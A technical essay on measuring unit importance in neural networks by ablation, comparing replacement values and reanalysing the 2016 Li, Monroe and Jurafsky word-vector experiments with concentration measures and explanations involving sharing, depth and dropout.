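Searching for the best constant might repair some of the damage from ablation as well as avoid extra damage. For a whole block of hidden units, the search can adjust hundreds of output values, and the best combination may be one that the network never produces. Li and Janson would reply that no constant can restore information about the input. But a constant can correct a fault unrelated to the component, such as a general bias towards one answer. They avoid this by measuring loss against the intact network's own predictions, so that no replacement can score better than the original. The importance score instead uses loss measured against the correct answer. Optimal ablation still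 gives the lowest importance score of the four methods, and that score can be negative.

For single units there is less room for such repairs, and an experimenter can easily search for the best constant by trying twenty values across the unit's observed range and keeping the one with the lowest loss. It is safer to choose the constant on one set of examples and calculate the score on another, because the lowest of twenty measured losses will be slightly too low by chance.

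### How much the choice matters in practice

Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated 156 components, each an attention head or a whole block of hidden units. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was only 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. By their argument, at least two-thirds of the loss measured with the other methods for a typical component was spoofing.

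The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson treated counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with other names, as the best of the older methods, and correlated each method's ranking with it. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Zero ablation clearly produced a different ranking, although agreement with counterfactual ablation does not prove that a ranking is correct. These components are much larger than single units, whose scores may be more or less sensitive to the replacement value.

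In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that the replacement value can matter enormously in one experiment and very little in another on the same components. Oskin trained a language model with GPT-2-small's architecture. For each prediction, he identified a circuit, the small set of hidden units and attention channels that contributed most to that prediction.

| Experiment | Zero | Mean | Resample |
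|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit replaced: prediction changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Everything except the circuit replaced: prediction survived | 33% | 5% | 3% |

When Oskin replaced only the circuit, the large contributions to the answer disappeared whatever the replacement value. Zero did have an advantage when Oskin kept the circuit and replaced everything else, but it was unrelated to the circuit's quality. Most contributions in this model push away from the predicted word and largely cancel those that push towards it. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes this opposition, so the evidence for the predicted word can end up stronger than in the intact model.

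Erasing a single unit resembles the experiment in which Oskin replaced only the circuit, so the difference of seven percentage points is the more relevant result. The choice of replacement value may still matter, however. Oskin recorded only whether the predicted word changed, and a measure of this kind can miss a tenfold difference in loss, as the verb unit shows. The circuits also consisted of the strongest contributors, for which the lost information probably outweighs any spoofing. It may not do so for a moderately important unit.

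In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five language models of about a billion parameters each and classified the errors in the models' writing by the symptoms of human language disorders. They got qualitatively similar results whether they set the chosen parameters to zero or to their mean. But they replaced weights rather than activations, and the weights in a large matrix usually average close to zero, so the two replacements may have been nearly identical.

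### A practical rule

Researchers who report importance scores should use at least two replacements and check whether the units rank similarly under each. The mean and zero are a good first pair because they require little computation and fail in different ways. For units that switch between distinct states, resampling is a useful third option.

Before ablating any units, the experimenter should record each unit's mean and standard deviation on the intact network. If a unit ranks high when replaced with zero but low when replaced with its mean, and that mean is many standard deviations from zero, its high rank is probably due to the replacement value. A high rank under both replacements is much better evidence that the unit matters. The report should include how many of the top ten units are the same under both, since the correlation over all units can be high even when the top units change.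 If the rankings disagree about a unit that matters to the conclusion, measuring the network's loss with that unit held at a range of constants will show whether the damage disappears at any of them.

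## Comparing layers: the 2016 experiment of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky

Li and colleagues set input dimensions and hidden units to zero and used the relative score to measure their importance. They give fairly strong evidence that a few input dimensions dominate, but they support the claim that importance is more even in later layers only with heat maps, which make it hard to tell a layer with low scores from one with even scores.

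### Eight tasks and one design

Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight tasks, each with two intermediate layers of 50 tanh units. The 50-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors were trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of news text.

| Task | What the network predicts | Labels | Words in the input | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Grammatical category | 45 | 5 | 124,202 |
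| Named entities | Type of name, such as a person | 6 | 5 | 42,723 |
| Chunking | Whether the word begins or continues a phrase | 3 | 5 | 45,470 |
| Prefix | The word's prefix | 250 | 1 | 5,076 |
| Suffix | The word's suffix | 250 | 1 | 7,752 |
| Sentiment | The word's emotional tone | 3 | 1 | 446 |
| Word shape | Number of characters | 22 | 1 | 10,126 |
| Frequency | Logarithm of the word's count in Wikipedia | None (a number) | 1 | 15,050 |

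In the first three tasks, the right label depends on context ("walks" can be a noun or a verb), so the network receives the vectors of five words, the word itself and its neighbours, joined into one input of 250 numbers. In the other five tasks, it receives only the 50 numbers for the word itself.

### The dominant input dimensions

In the word2vec networks, each task had several input dimensions that scored clearly higher than the others, and some tasks shared important dimensions. Part-of-speech tagging and chunking shared dimension 34, while named entities, prefixes and suffixes shared dimensions 4 and 31. These numbers are only positions in a list, so dimension 31 of word2vec has no connection with dimension 31 of GloVe.

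The GloVe networks had a simpler pattern. Dimension 31 dominated in almost every task, and when Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 took its place. Importance spread over most of the remaining 48 dimensions only after they removed both and retrained again.

To find out what the two dimensions encode, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky compared each dimension's magnitude with how common the word is. The fit was good for dimension 31 (R² = 0.55) and weaker for dimension 26 (R² = 0.27). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another explains, so the correlations are about 0.74 and 0.52 in size. "Frequency dimension" is a rough label for dimension 26, because this relationship leaves almost three-quarters of its variation unexplained.

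The two positions also stand out in individual vectors. GloVe Explorer's *Explainer*, a teaching site, shows the 50-number GloVe vector for "king". Its two largest entries in absolute value are −2.223 at position 26 and 1.993 at position 31. They account for 31% of the vector's squared length, compared with the 4% that two entries would account for if all 50 were the same size.

Later work also found a strong frequency component in larger GloVe vectors. *A Mechanism for Producing Aligned Latent Spaces with Autoencoders* (2021) took the 300-dimensional vectors of the 500,000 most frequent words and computed their top singular vector, the direction that captures the most of their combined squared length. The more common a word was, the more closely its vector lined up with that direction. But a direction can mix many coordinates, so this does not mean that one coordinate of the larger vectors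 would dominate an ablation experiment.

Li and colleagues reported no word2vec dimension with a strong link to frequency, and suggested that this is because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training. Their results support the contrast between the two methods, since the word2vec network's error in predicting frequency was three times that of the GloVe network. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found a related difference after training both kinds of vector on the same Wikipedia text. GloVe vectors were fairly similar for words in the same frequency range but not for words in different ranges, and word2vec lacked this pattern.

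Word2vec also shows frequency effects. In the same 2022 experiment, pairs of the most common words were more similar than pairs from any other combination of frequencies, under both methods. Stanford NLP's GloVe project page describes bands across the word vectors that become more pronounced as words become more common, and its author knows of no method that avoids them. Word2vec probably also holds some information about frequency, spread over more coordinates.

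Replacing values with zero may have exaggerated the importance of dimension 31. If most common words have a large value there, as "king" does, zero is an unusual value for them, and part of the rise in loss comes from the replacement, as it did for the verb unit in the earlier example. Repeating the measurement with the dimension's mean would show how large that part is. This would be easy to do, since the 50-dimensional vectors from Wikipedia and news text are still available for download from Stanford NLP.

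### What removal and dropout cost

The paper gives test results for each way of training the networks. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the mean squared error in predicting log frequency (lower is better).

| Task | GloVe | GloVe without 31 | GloVe without 31 and 26 | GloVe with dropout | word2vec | word2vec with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
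| Part of speech | 91.2 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| Named entities | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Chunking | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 89.3 |
| Prefix | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| Suffix | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 23.9 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| Sentiment | 85.7 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| Word shape | 25.6 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| Frequency (error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 | 0.861 | 1.059 | 1.486 |

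Removing both dimensions and retraining raised part-of-speech accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4%. This 0.2-point gain is probably noise. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, trained each of 269 versions of a part-of-speech tagger twice, changing only the random seed. The median difference within a pair was 0.17 percentage points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 0.78. Their taggers were recurrent networks trained on only 500 sentences, so the variation may be smaller in the networks of Li and colleagues, but it would have to be much smaller for a 0.2-point gain to be meaningful.

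Accuracy fell most on the sentiment task, from 85.7% to 81.8% after dimension 31 was removed. The test set has only 446 words, so the fall amounts to about 17 words. Accuracy then rose to 86.0% when dimension 26 was also removed, which would be odd if the network needed dimension 31.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky state that performance did not drop after they removed both dimensions, but results got worse on two tasks. Word-shape accuracy fell from 25.6% to 25.0%, which could easily be chance. The error in frequency prediction rose by 18%, from 0.349 to 0.413, as expected after removing two dimensions that track frequency. That is still far below the word2vec network's error of 1.059, so the other 48 GloVe dimensions must contain a good deal of information about frequency, which a network can learn to use when the two obvious sources are missing.

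Li and colleagues trained some networks with a dropout rate of 0.2, so each affected unit had a one-in-five chance of being off at any training step. In these networks, by contrast, importance was spread more evenly over the input dimensions. With GloVe vectors, dimensions 26 and 31 lost most of their influence in most tasks but still stood out in frequency prediction.

The change in training that evened out importance also made most of these networks worse at their tasks. Part-of-speech accuracy fell from 91.2% to 85.7%, so the tagger made over 60% more errors, and the error in frequency prediction more than doubled. Among the GloVe networks, only suffix prediction improved, by 3.1 points. An even spread of importance is therefore not a sign of a better network. These networks' importance scores are also hard to compare in size with the other networks' scores, because the relative score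 divides by the original loss. A less accurate network usually has a higher original loss, which lowers its scores.

In their survey of work on single units, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) attribute the contrast to GloVe models trained with and without dropout. But Li and colleagues applied dropout when training the task networks, and the word vectors were the same in both cases. The experiment shows that the same input can produce concentrated or spread-out importance, depending on how the network above it learns to use it.

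### The layer heat maps

To compare layers, Li and colleagues drew a grid with one row per layer and one column per unit, and coloured each cell by the logarithm of the unit's importance score. The grid for part-of-speech tagging is in the main text, and the grids for other tasks are in the appendix.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky observed that the colours are generally lighter in the higher layers and took this to mean that importance is more equal there. In their account, the network draws its information from a few important input dimensions, so losing one does a lot of damage. In the higher layers, "the information is spread across different units and the importance scores are generally lower", so the final decision is more robust to a change in any one unit.

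This account combines two claims, that later units have lower scores and that the scores within a later layer are more even. Either can be true without the other. If every unit in a layer had a tenth of the importance of its counterpart in the layer below, the scores would be lower but no more even.

Dividing every score in a row by ten would make the whole row lighter on a logarithmic colour scale, but it would not change the contrast between cells, because every logarithm would fall by the same amount. A row's lightness therefore shows how high its scores are, and only the contrast within the row shows how even they are. The lighter colours are good evidence of lower scores, which is enough to support the authors' point about robustness, but they are not evidence of evenness. The authors may also have seen less contrast in the higher rows, but they did not measure it.

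The scale also makes contrast hard to judge by eye. Units with scores of 1 and 0.1 differ in colour exactly as much as units with scores of 0.001 and 0.0001, although the second pair has almost no effect on the network. A layer in which one unit accounts for nearly all the importance can still look varied because of colour differences among units that hardly matter.

Later readers have mostly remembered the claim about evenness. In their survey, Belinkov and Glass summarise the finding as information being "more distributed in hidden layers than in the input layer" and do not mention that the scores were lower.

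### The effective number of units

Separating the two claims requires one number for the size of the scores in a layer and another for their concentration. The total or the average will do for size, though the total of single-unit scores is not the damage that erasing the whole layer would cause. For concentration, a convenient measure is the effective number of units. The experimenter first divides each unit's importance score by the layer's total to get its share, p, and then computes

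N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

Suppose a layer has four units with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares are 0.64, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.655, so the effective number is 1/0.655, or about 1.5. The layer is nearly as concentrated as if only one unit mattered. If all four shares were 0.25, the squares would add up to 0.25 and the effective number would be 4. The effective number always lies between 1 and the number of units in the layer.

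*Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains the sum of squares as a probability. If you draw a unit at random twice, with each unit's chance equal to its share, the sum of squares is the chance of getting the same unit both times. That chance is 65.5% in the concentrated layer and 25% in the even one. Physicists use the same sum to tell whether a quantum state extends over a whole material or is concentrated at a few sites.

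Multiplying every score in a layer by the same positive number changes the total but not each score's share of it, so the effective number stays the same. The table shows four imaginary layers.

| Layer | Importance scores | Total | Highest score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.08, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 |
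| D | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 |

If A is the input layer, then B, C and D could each be a later layer that is more robust to losing its most important unit. B is a scaled-down copy of A, C has the same total as A but is more even, and D has a lower total and is more even. Li and colleagues' account corresponds to D, but the colours would also be lighter overall in B.

An equivalent formula shows what drives the number down. If μ is the mean score in a layer of n units and s is the standard deviation of the scores, then

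N_eff = n / (1 + s²/μ²).

The effective number equals the layer's width, n, when all the scores are equal, and half the width when their standard deviation equals their mean. Dividing the effective number by n makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

Another common measure of the effective number is e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the shares. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the two measures for shares that describe patterns of activity and connectivity instead of single units. They agree when all the nonzero shares are equal. Otherwise the entropy version is higher, because it gives more weight to small shares. For layer A it is 2.0 instead of 1.5. Either measure is acceptable as long as the experimenter uses the same one for every layer.

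### Negative scores and noise

A share makes sense only if no score is negative, but importance scores can be. Take four units with scores of 0.5, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.3. They add up to 0.2, so the "shares" are 2.5, 2, −2 and −1.5, and the formula gives a meaningless effective number of 0.06. The heat maps have a similar problem because a negative number has no ordinary logarithm. Li and colleagues do not explain how they coloured units with negative scores.

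One solution is to use absolute values. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) defines the measure this way, as the square of the summed absolute values divided by the sum of the squares. For the four units above, this gives 2.56/0.66, or 3.9. Another is to set negative scores to zero, which gives 0.81/0.41, or 2.0. The first result measures how many units affect the loss in either direction, and the second measures how many the network benefits from. For a claim about how many units a network relies on, it is better to set negative scores to zero and report the negative total separately.

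A third option is to square the scores before computing shares, as *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does for the contributions of single neurons. It then divides the entropy of those shares by the maximum possible entropy, so that 1 means a perfectly even layer. Squaring removes the signs but also gives large scores much more weight. For layer A, the index is 0.51 with ordinary shares and 0.09 with squared ones, so values from the two methods are not comparable.

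Measurement error is a less obvious problem, and it affects weak layers most. Suppose a layer has 50 units, of which one has a true score of 0.1 nats and the others have no effect, so the true effective number is 1. If each measured score has a standard error of 0.01, the other 49 units will get small positive or negative scores by chance. Taking absolute values counts all of these as importance and gives an effective number of about 16. Setting negative scores to zero reduces it only to about 7.

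Suppose instead that the important unit's true score is only 0.02. If the measurement error is the same and we again take absolute values, the effective number rises above 30, although still only one unit matters. Noise alone can therefore make a layer with lower scores look more even, which is the pattern at issue in the 2016 heat maps. Noise was probably a minor factor in part-of-speech tagging, which had hundreds of thousands of examples, but it could be substantial in sentiment, which had 4,950 examples for training and 446 for testing.

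The best remedy is to use more examples. A quick check is to recompute the effective number after zeroing every score less than two standard errors above zero. In the layer with a true score of 0.1, this gives about 1.5. The cut-off also discards units that make small but real contributions, so it makes a layer look more concentrated than it is. It is therefore worth reporting the effective number with and without the cut-off.

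### Gaps in the published account

Li and colleagues published no concentration statistic and no table of the scores behind the heat maps, so nobody can calculate the effective numbers from the paper. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to guess some details of the method.

The most important of these concerns the five-word window. The part-of-speech network has 250 inputs, but Li and colleagues treat its input layer as having 50 dimensions and do not specify for which words in the window they set a dimension to zero. They changed 5 of the 250 inputs if they erased dimension 31 for all five words, but only 1 if they erased it just for the word to be labelled.

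This matters for the comparison between layers, because erasing a hidden unit changes only one number. Suppose that every input and every hidden unit had a score of 0.01 and that the effects of erasing several inputs added up. Erasing a dimension at all five positions would then give it a score of 0.05, and the input layer would look five times as important per unit as the hidden layers. If Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased each dimension at only one position, the comparison is fairer, but the heat map leaves out the other 200 inputs.

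The five tasks with a single word as input do not have this problem. Their input layer and both hidden layers have 50 units each, so they are the best test of whether scores in later layers are lower or more even. In their text, however, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky describe the part-of-speech grid.

The captions of the layer heat maps also do not state which word vectors were used. If the networks used GloVe, dimension 31 alone could make the input layer look highly concentrated. The contrast with the hidden layers might be weaker with word2vec, where several dimensions stood out in each task.

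Finally, the paper reports no repeated training runs. By contrast, *Shannon observables* (2025) reports the fall in accuracy after erasing each hidden unit in ten separately trained networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has three hidden layers of five units, which gives 50 erasures per layer. A difference between layers that recurs across the ten networks is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one of them.

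Dimension 31 of the GloVe vectors is the same input in every run, so its scores can be averaged directly across runs. Hidden units don't correspond across runs in this way, and the most important unit may be the 7th in one network and the 40th in the next. Averaging their scores by position would make importance look evenly spread within a hidden layer, even if it was concentrated in a few units in each run. The experimenter should instead compute each layer's total score and effective number within each run, then average those across runs.

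## Why early dimensions would matter singly and later units would share the load

Li and colleagues explained their heat maps by saying that the network draws the information it uses from a few input dimensions and then spreads it over many hidden units. Several other mechanisms would produce similar heat maps. One would lower the scores of later units without making them more even, and another would come from how importance is measured rather than from the network.

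### One signal shared among many units

Suppose a network chooses between two answers and its logit for the correct one is 4. It gives that answer a probability of 0.982, so its loss is 0.018. The logit comes from k units in one layer, each of which supplies 4/k. Erasing one of them leaves a logit of 4 − 4/k, and the loss rises by

ln(1 + e^(−(4 − 4/k))) − ln(1 + e^(−4)).

| Units sharing the logit (k) | Logit after erasing one | Rise in loss (nats) | Sum of the rises over all k units | Rise after erasing all k at once |
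|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.122 | 0.675 |
| 50 | 3.92 | 0.0015 | 0.075 | 0.675 |

The layer carries the same information for every k. But an experimenter who erases one unit at a time would find one vital unit when k is 1 and fifty almost useless units when k is 50. The effective number of units equals k, so sharing a signal makes the scores lower and more even.

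The sum of the scores also falls, by a factor of nine, because the loss hardly changes with the logit while the network is still confident. If the damage were proportional to the signal lost, the sum would not fall. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) considers an output that is the plain average of n units, each with a value of 1 and a small probability p of failing. The output falls by p on average, whatever n is, but the variance is about p/n, compared with about p when the output rests on a single unit. Sharing makes the damage more predictable without reducing its average, so the lower total in the table comes from the logarithmic loss.

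Every unit in the first hidden layer receives every input dimension, so a signal can easily spread from one dimension to many hidden units. If all 50 units pass on some of what they receive from dimension 31, erasing that dimension removes the signal from all of them, while erasing one hidden unit removes a fiftieth of it. The rows for k = 1 and k = 50 could therefore describe the same signal at two points in the same network.

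Such sharing requires more units than the task needs. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, point out that a network with the minimum number of units for a required accuracy cannot lose any of them, and that real networks tolerate losses because people build them larger than that. For one hidden layer whose units output values between 0 and 1, they prove that a network can lose any n units and stay within its permitted error if

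n ≤ (ε − ε′)/w,

where ε is the permitted error, ε′ is the error of the intact network and w is the largest absolute weight from a hidden unit to the output. With ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.04 and w = 0.02, any three units can go. Halving the largest weight doubles the number to six.

A layer with spare units does not necessarily spread a signal across them, however. Retraining showed that the GloVe vectors contained enough information for most tasks without dimension 31, but the original networks still relied on it. Whether a layer shares a signal among its units depends on the weights that training happens to produce.

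### How a change grows or shrinks on its way to the output

A change to an early unit passes through more layers than a change to a late one, and each layer can amplify it. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) fed a curve of gradually changing inputs through networks with random weights and measured the length of the resulting curve in each layer. When the weights were large enough, the length grew exponentially with depth. The proof tracks the gap between two neighbouring points on the curve, so the same reasoning implies that a disturbance starting in any layer grows exponentially with the number of layers after it.

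Raghu and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points in the first layer but by barely 2 in the fifth. This is strong evidence that early layers are more sensitive, but adding noise to all of a layer's weights at once is a different intervention from erasing one unit.

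El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derived a bound that is closer to ablation. They treat a crashed unit as one that sends zero, which is exactly zero ablation. If one unit crashes in layer l of a network with L hidden layers, their bound on the change in the output is

C · w₍L+1₎ · (K · N₍l+1₎ · w₍l+1₎) · … · (K · N₍L₎ · w₍L₎).

C is the largest absolute value the unit can output, which is 1 for a tanh unit. N is the number of units in a layer, and w is the largest absolute weight into that layer, with w₍L+1₎ for the weights into the output. K is the steepest slope of the squashing function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the standard logistic function. The formula reduces to C · w₍L+1₎ for a crash in the last hidden layer, and a crash in an earlier layer adds one bracketed factor for each hidden layer after it.

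The bound grows towards the input if K · N · w is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For a layer of 50 tanh units, K · N · w equals 1 when the largest weight is 0.02. If the largest weight into each layer of a network like that of Li and colleagues is 0.1, the bound is 0.1 for a unit in the second hidden layer and 0.5 for one in the first. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui do not count inputs as units, but the same argument gives a bound of 2.5 for an input dimension with a value of 1.

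These figures assume the worst case, in which every weight is as large as the largest one and all the changes have the same sign. If the weights have random signs, most of the changes cancel, and a sum over N units grows with √N instead of N. With 50 units and weights of typical size 0.1, each layer then multiplies the change by about √50 × 0.1, or 0.71, so the change shrinks even though the worst-case bound grows fivefold per layer. Saturated units shrink it further. At an activation of 0.9, the slope of tanh is 0.19, so a small change in a unit's input changes its output by less than a fifth as much.

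El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, tested how the effect of losing a unit depends on its depth, using small random networks with four layers of four units. They crashed each unit in turn while varying the slope K. Crashes further from the output caused smaller average errors when K was below 1 and larger ones when K was above 1. The turning point may be different in other networks, since width and weights also matter. In their ReLU networks, the error on the worst input was about 100 times the error on an average input, so a worst-case bound is a poor guide to an importance score, which is an average.

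Amplification explains the lower scores that Li and colleagues reported in later layers, but not the change in the effective number of units. All the units in a layer have the same layers after them, so amplification multiplies their scores by roughly the same factor, which leaves the effective number unchanged.

The size of this amplification in the 2016 networks is also uncertain. They had only two hidden layers, and training can change how much a network amplifies. In one of Raghu and colleagues' image classifiers, changes grew exponentially with depth only after training had enlarged the weights from a standard starting scale. Li and colleagues published no weights, so it is unknown whether their taggers amplified or damped early changes.

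### Where the input dimensions come from

If training happens to put a widely useful property into one coordinate of the word vectors, the tagger receives that property through a single input. Word frequency appears to be such a property in the GloVe vectors. A few unusually large coordinates in transformers, the networks behind current language models, also correlate with word frequency.

GloVe's objective does not explain why a property such as word frequency would end up in a single coordinate. GloVe adjusts its vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, matches the logarithm of how often the words occur near each other. Rotating the whole space leaves every dot product unchanged, so the objective has the same value whether frequency lies along one axis or is mixed across all 50. The likely cause is GloVe's training algorithm, AdaGrad, which keeps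 a separate step size for each coordinate, but this explanation would need its own test.

The size of a coordinate may matter as much as its content. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that weight multiplies. The changed weight then multiplies the same input, so the effect of the change on the next layer's sum is proportional to the square of the input. In the GloVe vector for "king", dimensions 26 and 31 account for 31% of the squared length. After one training step on that word, these two dimensions have, on average, about eleven times the effect of the others.

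A tagger would therefore learn to use the dimensions with large values sooner, if they contain anything useful, leaving less error for the others to correct. This would also explain why dimension 26 took over when dimension 31 was removed. If this is right, the tagger relies on these dimensions partly because their values are large, and it might have relied on others if all 50 had been on the same scale.

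Both versions of the explanation predict a sharp contrast between the input layer and the first hidden layer. Neither predicts a difference between the first and second hidden layers, because both hidden layers learn from the task.

### Zero as a large displacement

If an input dimension has mean m and standard deviation s over the test words, its average squared displacement is m² + s² under zero ablation and s² under mean ablation. For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, these are 5 and 1. The mean works like an extra bias for every unit in the first hidden layer, and zero ablation removes that bias along with the dimension's variation.

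Setting values to zero would inflate the scores of input dimensions more than those of hidden units. A tanh activation lies between −1 and 1, so setting it to zero changes it by at most 1. GloVe coordinates have no such limit. For "king", setting dimensions 26 and 31 to zero changes each by about 2.

Whether these dimensions have large averages depends on which words are counted. Li and colleagues related word frequency to the magnitude of each dimension, but large positive and negative values could still cancel in the mean. If common words mostly share a sign, the mean over running text will be far from zero, because common words make up most of any text. A plain average over the public GloVe file mainly describes rare words, because they make up most of its roughly 400,000 entries.

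Replacing a value with its dimension's average over the file could even change it more than replacing it with zero. If dimension 31 averaged −0.8 over the file, replacing the value for "king" with that average would move it by 2.8, whereas replacing it with zero would move it by 2.0. An ablation experiment should use the mean over the words in the test examples, counted as often as they occur there. Those words come from running text for part-of-speech tagging and from the list of test words for suffix prediction.

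*What is “unk” in the pretrained GloVe vector files (e.g. glove.6B.50d.txt)?* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Pennington, one of GloVe's creators, as recommending the average of all or some of the word vectors to represent an unknown word. This makes the mean a natural replacement value in ablation, and a better justified one than the all-zero vector, because it gives the network a typical value in place of one that belongs to a particular word.

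A high score under zero ablation still shows that the network depends substantially on the dimension, but perhaps only because training adapted it to a large constant value there.

### Training that rewards spreading

Training with dropout directly favours networks that spread a signal across many units, because spreading it reduces the noise that dropout adds to the logit, and that noise usually raises the loss. In the earlier example with a logit of 4, suppose that training switches each unit off with a probability of 0.2 and scales up the others to keep the average the same. If one unit supplies the whole logit, the logit has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If 50 units share it equally, the variance is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.28.

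Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and no squashing function. Each hidden unit i has a vector of incoming weights, vᵢ, and a vector of outgoing weights, uᵢ. They showed that training such a network with dropout minimises, on average,

squared error + λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ‖vᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − θ)/θ,

where θ is the probability of keeping a unit and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For a dropout rate of 0.2, λ is 0.25. Let sᵢ = ‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ‖ be the strength of unit i. For a given total strength, the sum of squares is smallest when all the strengths are equal. A total of 4 gives a sum of 16 if one unit has all of it, and a sum of 4 if four units have 1 each. In these linear networks, some set of weights with equal strengths always computes the same function, so the network can spread its signal without losing accuracy.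 Mianjy and colleagues conclude that every optimal network has equal strengths.

The dropout penalty is closely related to the effective number of units, N_eff, which measures how concentrated the importance scores are. If we compute N_eff from the strengths sᵢ instead of the scores, the penalty equals λ(Σ sᵢ)²/N_eff. At a fixed total strength, dropout therefore pushes N_eff up.

In this simple model, the strengths also determine the importance scores. Erasing unit i from a network that fits its data exactly raises the squared error by sᵢ². At the dropout optimum, where the fit is not quite exact, erasing it raises the error by (1 + 2λ)sᵢ², so in both cases units of equal strength have equal scores. Large weights were a misleading sign of importance in Mozer and Smolensky's toy problem, but Mianjy and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs on the same scale, which rules out most of the complications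 that can make weights misleading.

The theorem does not apply directly to Li and colleagues' taggers. Rearranging the hidden units of a tanh network usually changes what the network computes. The theorem also concerns hidden units, whereas Li and colleagues described the effect of dropout on input dimensions, whose values stay fixed while the tagger trains.

In a linear model with fixed inputs, dropout, which switches off inputs at random, adds a penalty of λ Σ wⱼ²xⱼ². The penalty depends on each input's contribution, wⱼxⱼ, so equal contributions are penalized equally, whether they come from a large input and a small weight or the reverse. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) likewise found dropout insensitive to the rescaling of input features. Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, does depend on scale, because a large coordinate can make the same contribution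 with a smaller weight and so a smaller penalty. Dropout therefore removes one advantage that dimensions 26 and 31 might have had.

Dropout probably does more than impose the penalty. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) distinguishes the penalty from a second effect, which comes from the randomness of individual training steps. Recurrent language models in that paper did worse when each step averaged over several random patterns of dropped units, which reduces that randomness.

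In experiments, dropout makes networks more robust to losing units, up to a point. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All the networks trained with dropout could lose three units and keep their average output error below 0.15, but the one trained without it could not. Only the networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 could lose a unit and keep the error below 0.03.

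Morcos and colleagues suspected that this protection might extend only up to the dropout rate used in training. A network could withstand dropout if the information in one unit were copied to a few others, and further copies would add little. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the chance of losing every copy in the same training step is 4% with two copies and 0.8% with three. Such a network would perform well in training but could fail when an experimenter erases many more units.

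To test this, they trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with the true labels and some with random labels, which a network can only memorise. They then erased more and more units in random order. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of erased units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly, as the copying argument predicts. The networks trained on true labels were much more robust, to about the same degree at every dropout rate.

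The limit on dropout's protection is therefore clear only in networks that memorise. A network that learns a real pattern may spread it across more units than dropout requires, perhaps because many units can detect the same pattern in slightly different ways. These tests also erased units cumulatively and measured accuracy, so they do not show how much the single-unit scores varied.

Batch normalisation, another training choice with similar effects, rescales each unit's values during training to a standard mean and spread. Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with it withstood cumulative erasure substantially better than those trained without it. Raghu and colleagues found that it reduces the growth of disturbances from layer to layer. This damping may partly explain the greater robustness, though neither group tested the connection.

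### What the 2016 results can separate

The table lists what each explanation predicts for a comparison between the input layer and later layers, assuming no other explanation applies.

| Explanation | Lower scores later | More even scores later | Where the change should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units share the signal | Yes | Yes | Wherever sharing increases |
| Early changes grow with depth | Yes | No | At every layer |
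| Word vectors concentrate a useful property | Yes | Yes | Between input and first hidden layer |
| Zero is far from the input's average | Yes | Yes | Between input and first hidden layer |
| Dropout rewards sharing | Depends on where dropout applies | Depends on where dropout applies | In the layers with dropout |

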